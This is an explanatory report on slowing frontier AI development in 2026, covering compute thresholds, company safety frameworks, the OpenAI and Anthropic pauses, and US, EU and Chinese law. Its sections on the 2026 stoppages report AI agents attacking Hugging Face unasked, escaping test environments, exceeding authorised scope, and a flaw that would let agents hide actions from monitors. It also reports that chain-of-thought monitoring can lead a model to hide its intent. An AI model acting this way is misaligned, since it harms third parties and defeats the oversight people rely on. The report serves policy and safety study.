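# Restraining frontier AI development: treaties, public acceptance and infrastructure limits

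## What is being restrained, and who could restrain it?

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, conditioning or stopping the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). It concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In 2026 these are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also write software, operate computers and work through long technical tasks with little supervision. Restraint can come from a company's decision, a national law or a treaty. Shortages of chips and electricity can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

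Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023. By late 2026, some of the people building frontier models were also asking for limits. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would slow the AI industry. A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

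### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is poor at following instructions or finishing a job. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning and other refinements after pretraining are called post-training. Inference means running a finished model, whether to answer a customer or to do work inside the company that built it.

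Large training runs are no longer the only way to improve frontier AI. Developers increasingly find their gains in post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers now let models use more computing power on each answer, which improves results without changing the weights. A ban on large training runs alone would not prevent either kind of improvement. The forum essay *We're Not Ready* gives a reason for caution about such bans. Methods and hardware would keep improving during a ban, so progress afterward could be faster, and the race more intense, than if nobody had paused. Writers on AI policy call this stored-up potential an overhang.

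Frontier AI development depends on three inputs: compute, algorithms and data, and skilled people. Compute, the computing power that trains or runs models, is the easiest for outsiders to see because it consists of specialised chips in large buildings with heavy electricity connections. Algorithms and data are the methods of training and the material that goes into it. Better methods deliver the same capability from less compute, and they are much harder to police because a research idea needs no conspicuous plant, although testing it still takes a lot of chips. Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in his own name, makes this one of his main worries about any international limit in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Skilled people have attracted less attention as a target, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*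 (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers as a possible measure.

Testing ideas takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, compared three developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute spending at each. Three companies are a small sample, but a rule based only on the size of the final run would miss most of what they spend on improving models.

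### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert their stocks into H100-equivalents, a unit named after the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia.

All the chip counts below assume that one H100-equivalent does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. This is 50% of an H100's approximate peak in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. The assumption is generous, since a run in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation would need about two and a half times as many chips. It therefore overstates what a hidden project could do with a given number of chips, which is the safer error for anyone worried about such a project.

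| Size of training run | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | about 12 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,160 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 58,000 |

Models of even the smallest of these sizes were rare until recently. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counted 11 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. The largest run in the table is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. A year later, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run and estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, which would take about 290,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Perhaps no developer had completed a run that large, but the public record is unreliable on this point because developers often publish too little for a direct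 estimate, and Epoch AI has had to infer the compute behind some models from their test scores.

### Five decisions that all pass for slowing down

Suppose a company sells a good model and plans a successor, Heron, that would probably be better than any existing system at finding software flaws.

The company could decline to build Heron by never starting the training run. Heron's abilities would then not exist, unless another developer produced them.

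A developer could start training a model and then pause. If tests six weeks into training showed signs of deception, for example, engineers could stop the run and lock away the half-trained weights. Capability would then stay the same during the pause, provided the pause covered the work that would increase it. Pauses differ a good deal in what they cover. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that smaller-scale research continued when Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January.

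Or it could gate each step. The engineers train Heron with a quarter of the planned compute, test it, and continue only if the results meet conditions the company wrote down beforehand. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form of this approach, in which if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and development does not continue until they are. With gating, Heron may arrive on time, late or never, depending on how the work on protections goes.

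Now suppose the company did none of this and Heron is finished. Its managers get nervous and delay the release by four months. Customers notice nothing, but a thief can still copy Heron's weights, and the company's own researchers can use it to develop its successor, so the frontier keeps advancing inside the company. Alternatively, the managers release Heron but restrict its use, with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks and a fuller version for vetted security firms. That might prevent a great deal of harm, but it doesn't make Heron any less capable.

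Declining, pausing and gating restrain capability, while delaying release and restricting use only limit access to a capability that already exists. A company can easily do one without the other. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is hostile to Anthropic, points out that the company released two new models on 9 November, the same month it was putting off its next training run.

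Restrictions on use are hard to separate from restrictions on development once models do a good share of AI research, because a rule about how a company uses its own model can then slow the next one down. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new model to train later ones. Although this is formally a restriction on use, it in effect delays the next step of development, so it makes sense to count it as a restriction on development. By the same reasoning, conditions that apply only just before a public launch should count only as a delayed release, whatever the company calls them.

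Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that favours a halt, separate a government's capacity to restrict training from its capacities to restrict post-training and inference. They argue that if dangerous systems already exist, rules about training come too late for those systems, and governments would have to control how people run them.

### Halting and approving

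Gating also requires someone to decide when the next step may go ahead. Carlsmith calls halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". He thinks green-lighting is considerably harder to organise, especially between rival states.

He sees a workable model within one country. A company that wants to train a more capable system would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is acceptably safe, to a regulator that builds no AI itself. The regulator's staff would see trade secrets, but they would not compete with the company, and the law could require them to keep the secrets confidential. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in much this way without making any, and several manufacturers stay in business.

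The arrangement is difficult between the United States and China because it requires developers to disclose secrets. If an American developer takes its safety case to an international body, the inspectors need to know how the system works to judge it. Some of them are Chinese, or might be working for Beijing, so Washington will assume that the methods leak. Each side will probably also suspect the other of running a hidden project on uncounted chips, and leaked methods would make such a project more dangerous. The approval process would then shorten the time the halt can hold. A halt on its own requires less disclosure, because inspectors can count chips and inspect buildings without reading a rival's algorithms.

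Carlsmith considers a few ways out. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leader would be giving up its lead. AI systems might one day check a safety case without revealing its contents. Or governments could leave approval for later and simply stop. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, leans that way: it would halt dangerous advances, and preserve access to existing safe applications, until development can proceed without the risks. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.)

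Carlsmith doubts that a pure halt could last for decades, because governments change and secret research is hard to detect. He thinks the time is most valuable if researchers use it to learn how to make real systems safe, though he allows that a pure halt might be worth having if the danger were extreme. His worry about secrets is also weaker if security at the companies is so poor that foreign spies already have everything. But if secrets are safe today, it looks very hard to persuade the leading country to accept an international approval body.

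OpenAI has in effect proposed green-lighting, in which a developer must demonstrate safeguards before progress goes past each capability threshold. The company concedes in its statement that applying such standards will take judgment, but it does not name anyone to make those judgments.

### Why people want restraint, and why others reject it

One reason to restrain frontier AI is misuse. A system that finds software flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers, and similar worries apply to biological weapons. Another reason is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, grants that the damage was minimal but argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been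 catastrophic. This extrapolation from the incident is contestable.

The third reason is speed. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could help produce the next one faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but they did not ask for a pause. Pacing means slowing development so that safety work can keep up.

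Opponents object for different reasons. Some think loss of control is far-fetched, and so reject most of the case for restraint. Others accept the danger but object that delay postpones medical and economic benefits, or that a careful country would lose its lead to a careless or authoritarian one. Amodei belongs partly in this group. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants it to go slower. Carlsmith, who broadly supports restraint, fears that an international regime strong enough to work could concentrate power dangerously.

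Some critics also suspect Amodei's motives. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to bind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and complains that the company's race to the front draws others into racing.

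### Who could do it

Few companies develop frontier AI. Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Any of them can slow down alone, but a leading company that does so gains only the time its rivals need to catch up. They can also try to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Even a firm agreement among the top five would leave out a lot of hardware, since Epoch estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

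Governments can bind every developer on their territory, which no company can do. The US and Chinese governments matter most because, in Epoch's data up to 2024, over half of the known large models came from the United States and a quarter from China. Neither government can legislate for the other country, and there is no world authority above them.

The chip suppliers hold a different kind of power. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Campaigners for a global shutdown claim in If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that this concentration would make it simple to stop production of new AI chips, but they admit that supervising the chips already in use would be harder. The suppliers have a strong commercial reason to keep selling, so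 in practice the power to halt production lies with the governments that can order them to stop.

Local authorities control land use, permits and often water for data centres, and can refuse a site regardless of national AI policy. Voters influence both local and national officials. After Democrats won sweeping victories in the US midterm elections of November 2026, The Business Times judged that the result and public concern about security and jobs had made AI safety legislation more likely.

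## Can AI companies hold themselves back?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their most advanced training in 2026, although no law required it. Long before then, both had published rules for when they would hold a model back, but those rules only partly explain their decisions.

### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published plan for when and how to restrict its own models. The company names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, which describes how capable a model would have to be for that danger to become serious. Staff and outside testers then run tests, called evaluations, to check whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the framework requires safeguards such as filters on the model's answers or stronger protection of its weights against theft.

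Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these documents, in September 2023, and other leading developers followed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how the policy applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons, which triggered stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic applied them and released the model. Crossing a threshold therefore delays a release only if the required safeguards are not ready.

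OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. Critical is therefore the threshold that matters most for capability restraint. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It had already been monitoring Astra's training and evaluations, and it then began monitoring all inference in which Astra could use software tools.

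Under the 2025 versions of both frameworks, each company made the final decision itself. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he appointed made it on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee could overrule the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made it together.

Anthropic can also rewrite its own rules. In 2023 it promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3, including the tests that would give early warning of Level 4. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy had broad thresholds for Level 4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated".

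Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, made a much bigger change by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change addresses the worry that pausing would let a less careful rival take the lead. But companies often lack a significant lead, so the exception covers many of the situations in which the pledge would have mattered.

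Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has said that the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly. Like Anthropic's change, this clause makes one company's caution depend on what others do, but it concerns the strength of safeguards, whereas Anthropic's change concerns whether to stop at all.

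Rules that an AI company sets for itself are a weak commitment because the company can change them. They may still be useful, because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do than to create a new duty.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Most of the stoppages came after AI agents got out of a test environment and into computer systems they had no permission to use.

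| Company | What it held back | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluation |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluation |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security testing with AI agents |
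| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, reported 28 September | Sale of existing models |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and some cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks, disclosed around 1 September | Sale of existing models |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller-scale research and new releases |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Safety, alignment and security work |

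OpenAI had also cut off staff access to one model by July. It explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had missed. This is a problem for any safety framework, because such frameworks depend on evaluations to reveal dangers before a model is used.

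OpenAI paused only part of its training in August. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

That pause led to a new procedure for emergency stops. Automated monitors look for worrying behaviour and are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting it. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must halt the training run or evaluation, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. An hour could therefore pass between detection and the halt, which is a long time for software that acts so quickly. OpenAI estimated the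 overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

The monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI's earlier research had found the technique can cause a model to hide its intent. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged the problem and said the training procedures were meant to keep it small.

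In September OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, broke out of their restricted environments and reached the live internet, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from the monitors. The pause was short, but it seems to have led to repairs that would not otherwise have been made before training continued. OpenAI gave this account in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

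Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It therefore counts only as a delayed release.

Anthropic was slower to admit to any pause. In mid-August it argued that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two statements may be compatible, since the pause covered only the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, but readers could not have inferred the pause from the August statement.

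### The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic's largest act of restraint is postponing its next pretraining run to January 2027. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to any incident, and said Anthropic would extend it if needed.

Anthropic is using the delay to move staff and secure its systems. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. If the transfers last, they may slow capability work by more than the six-week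 delay, though Anthropic has published no estimate of the effect.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its share-listing prospectus, filed on 26 October. Among the risk factors, it said the delay lasted more than a month and was meant to protect model weights against theft, and it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei's essay a month later gave better alignment as a second purpose.

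NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* misleadingly described the delay as a pause that had already lasted more than a month. The original start date was in November, and Anthropic filed the prospectus before November began. If both documents concern the same run, as Tech Trenches assumes, Anthropic had told investors that it had decided to start late, and no run had stopped. The delay was still under way in early December.

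The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. This probably delays each generation by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants from Congress.

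### How far can outsiders trust these accounts?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, since the company itself decides what counts as capability research, which must wait, and what counts as safety research, which need not. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches found no commitment in it to have anyone check the 14 days or publish a log.

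The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay of more than a month is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability. Even Tech Trenches accepts on those grounds that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus doesn't show how firm the November plan was.

Anthropic kept releasing products after Amodei's first essay. A week later, on 19 September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources saying that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared three days after that report. Anthropic says it has paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that the company had kept updating its top models, Mythos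 and Fable.

These releases show that the pretraining delay has cost Anthropic little revenue so far. The delay could still be real, because a model on sale in November was pretrained months earlier, and a gap in pretraining would affect products only later.

The companies say that holding back has lost them time. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Amodei argued that six weeks is very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is about half of that lead. He had also written in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

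The financial cost looks small by comparison. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

None of this shows what either company would do if a pause would probably make it lose the lead permanently. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. He says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The 14-day wait slightly slows Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI.

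### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and have much the same access as its employees. They could check some of the claims that people without that access can't. Amodei's September essay made them the first step of a three-step plan, and Anthropic committed to that step unilaterally. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement also from September, recommends similar steps across the industry.

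METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, it found that the company's AI was improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. This is about the most useful finding an outsider could offer anyone deciding whether to slow down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see.

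METR and the research group Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in a pilot review at OpenAI, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

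Evaluators find things that the companies missed. They would be better able than anyone else to confirm a pause, if the company let them publish the dates. But access alone doesn't give them the power to order one.

### Why rivals find it hard to agree

Much of the pressure inside the industry has been for a slowdown that binds everyone. In July, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help make one possible. The second step of Amodei's September plan was for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the third was for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the company's call for limits on superintelligence. They complained that OpenAI was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories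 applied comparable standards.

OpenAI proposed a measure on which such standards could rest. Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The company calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

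Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and is hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same text and counts tokens the same way. But it mostly tracks pretraining, so it could miss gains from reinforcement learning or from using more computing power per answer. OpenAI does want other evaluations used alongside it. The statement has no numerical limit or timetable, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in the post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced.

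Good safety practices can also spread without an agreement. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get the job. This also seems more likely to work for embedded evaluators than for a long halt, because a rival would give up far more by copying a halt.

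If the companies want to go further and agree on a slower pace, competition law is an obstacle. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the most serious restraints. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to train their next models later would resemble such a deal. Safety is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

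European competition law applies to agreements about technology as well as prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A regulator might well be more lenient with AI developers, because they would be holding back something they consider dangerous rather than something that protects the public, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

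Any company may slow down on its own, and several may do so at once if each decides independently. A public promise that says "we will if you will" is riskier, because a regulator could read it as an offer. Developers can ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer would not stop customers or competitors from suing. US law generally protects companies that lobby together for a rule binding all of them, so they have a good reason to take a joint slowdown to the government first.

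## What can governments require of developers at home?

The main AI laws in force in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and, in Europe and China, satisfy a regulator if they want to sell their models. None of these laws limits how capable a model may become, and rules that would apply to training itself have only been proposed.

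Heron, the imaginary model that is good at finding software flaws, can illustrate what each rule would change. Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue above $500 million trains it with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. At a steady rate, the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after two days and 10²⁶ after 20. Legislators have mostly set their compute thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Laws already on the books

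| Law | Trigger | Who can stop what | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody can block training or release | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Nobody can block training or release | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
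| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | The European Commission can restrict sales or order a withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | A service for the public that could influence opinion | Regulators can hold up a launch or suspend a service | Set by other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data |

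SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Heron's developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report on Heron by the time it releases the model. Because a company may use a model for months before selling it, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold, so the company can't avoid the law by splitting training into smaller runs.

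The law also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the developer promised in its framework to stop training at some level of danger, breaking that promise would be illegal. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A pledge like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026 would not bind a developer for long. The fine is also trivial for a company with Anthropic's cash reserves.

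New York's law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out this ban.

Audits go further than disclosure because an outsider checks whether the company does what it has published. Illinois' SB 315 contains duties similar to California's, and its main addition is independent audits. An auditor could report that Heron's developer had broken its own plan, but could not halt the run. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so Heron's developer could have declined it and lost only that defence.

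The EU has stronger powers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception and the Commission can designate smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. For Heron, that probably means before training starts, since the company has to reserve the chips in advance. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

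Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer. Forkast reports that the Commission has sent formal requests for information to over 30 AI companies. If Heron's developer failed to deal with a serious risk, the Commission could keep the model off the European market. But the Act excludes research and development before a model goes on sale, so the company could finish Heron and probably use it in its own research without breaking the rules. The prospect of losing European customers might still deter a company from training such a model.

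A Chinese company training the same model would also face different rules for development and sale. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, it would need to pass a security assessment, which mainly covers the system's output, and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. These measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public, and they contain no compute threshold.

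California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models, before training began, to have a written safety plan and a means of shutting the model down. The bill set no limit on how capable a model could be. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### Washington's voluntary accord and the fight over state laws

The federal government asks for less than California does. President Biden had ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

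Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. In the same speech he announced that US documents would call AI in general "super intelligence". So he was rejecting limits on the industry, but not necessarily endorsing machines that surpass people at everything.

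Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If Heron's developer had signed, an auditor might examine its controls, but the run could go ahead whatever the auditor found. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if a company falsely told the public that it was complying, because US law prohibits deceptive claims in business.

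The administration has also tried to block the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to use some federal funding as leverage. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

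There is a reasonable case for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so 50 sets of rules could cost a lot without making anyone safer. Ball's (2025) draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, proposed federal transparency rules and a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state laws. The title of Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos." The bill would also give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

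Zvi Mowshowitz calls it absurd to preempt state rules without a federal law to replace them. He thinks the newer proposals at least offer something in return. He could accept national rules on issues like content labels and deepfakes, but he would let states go further on frontier models. Amodei largely agrees. Because California's and New York's rules are so similar, the argument against a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general.

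Several milder bills are before Congress. One by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress Docket gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP, which the department could replace with another definition if Congress approved. Heron's developer could finish training the model, but selling it without taking part in the testing programme would cost at least $1 million a day. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would only have a federal institute publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

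In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills after AI agents escaped from test environments. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help a stricter bill reach a vote. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei calls for a law that binds only frontier developers. Under his first principle, a company would assess its alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. The second would require tests by government agencies or government-licensed outside bodies. The third would place evaluators inside every frontier company, an arrangement that Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* likens to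 banking supervision.

Under the testing principle, authorities could block the training, internal use and release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, provided they followed a defined procedure, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had earlier called for the government to be able to "block or deter the deployment" of dangerous models. Extending the power to training is a large step, because a regulator could then prevent a dangerous capability from being developed.

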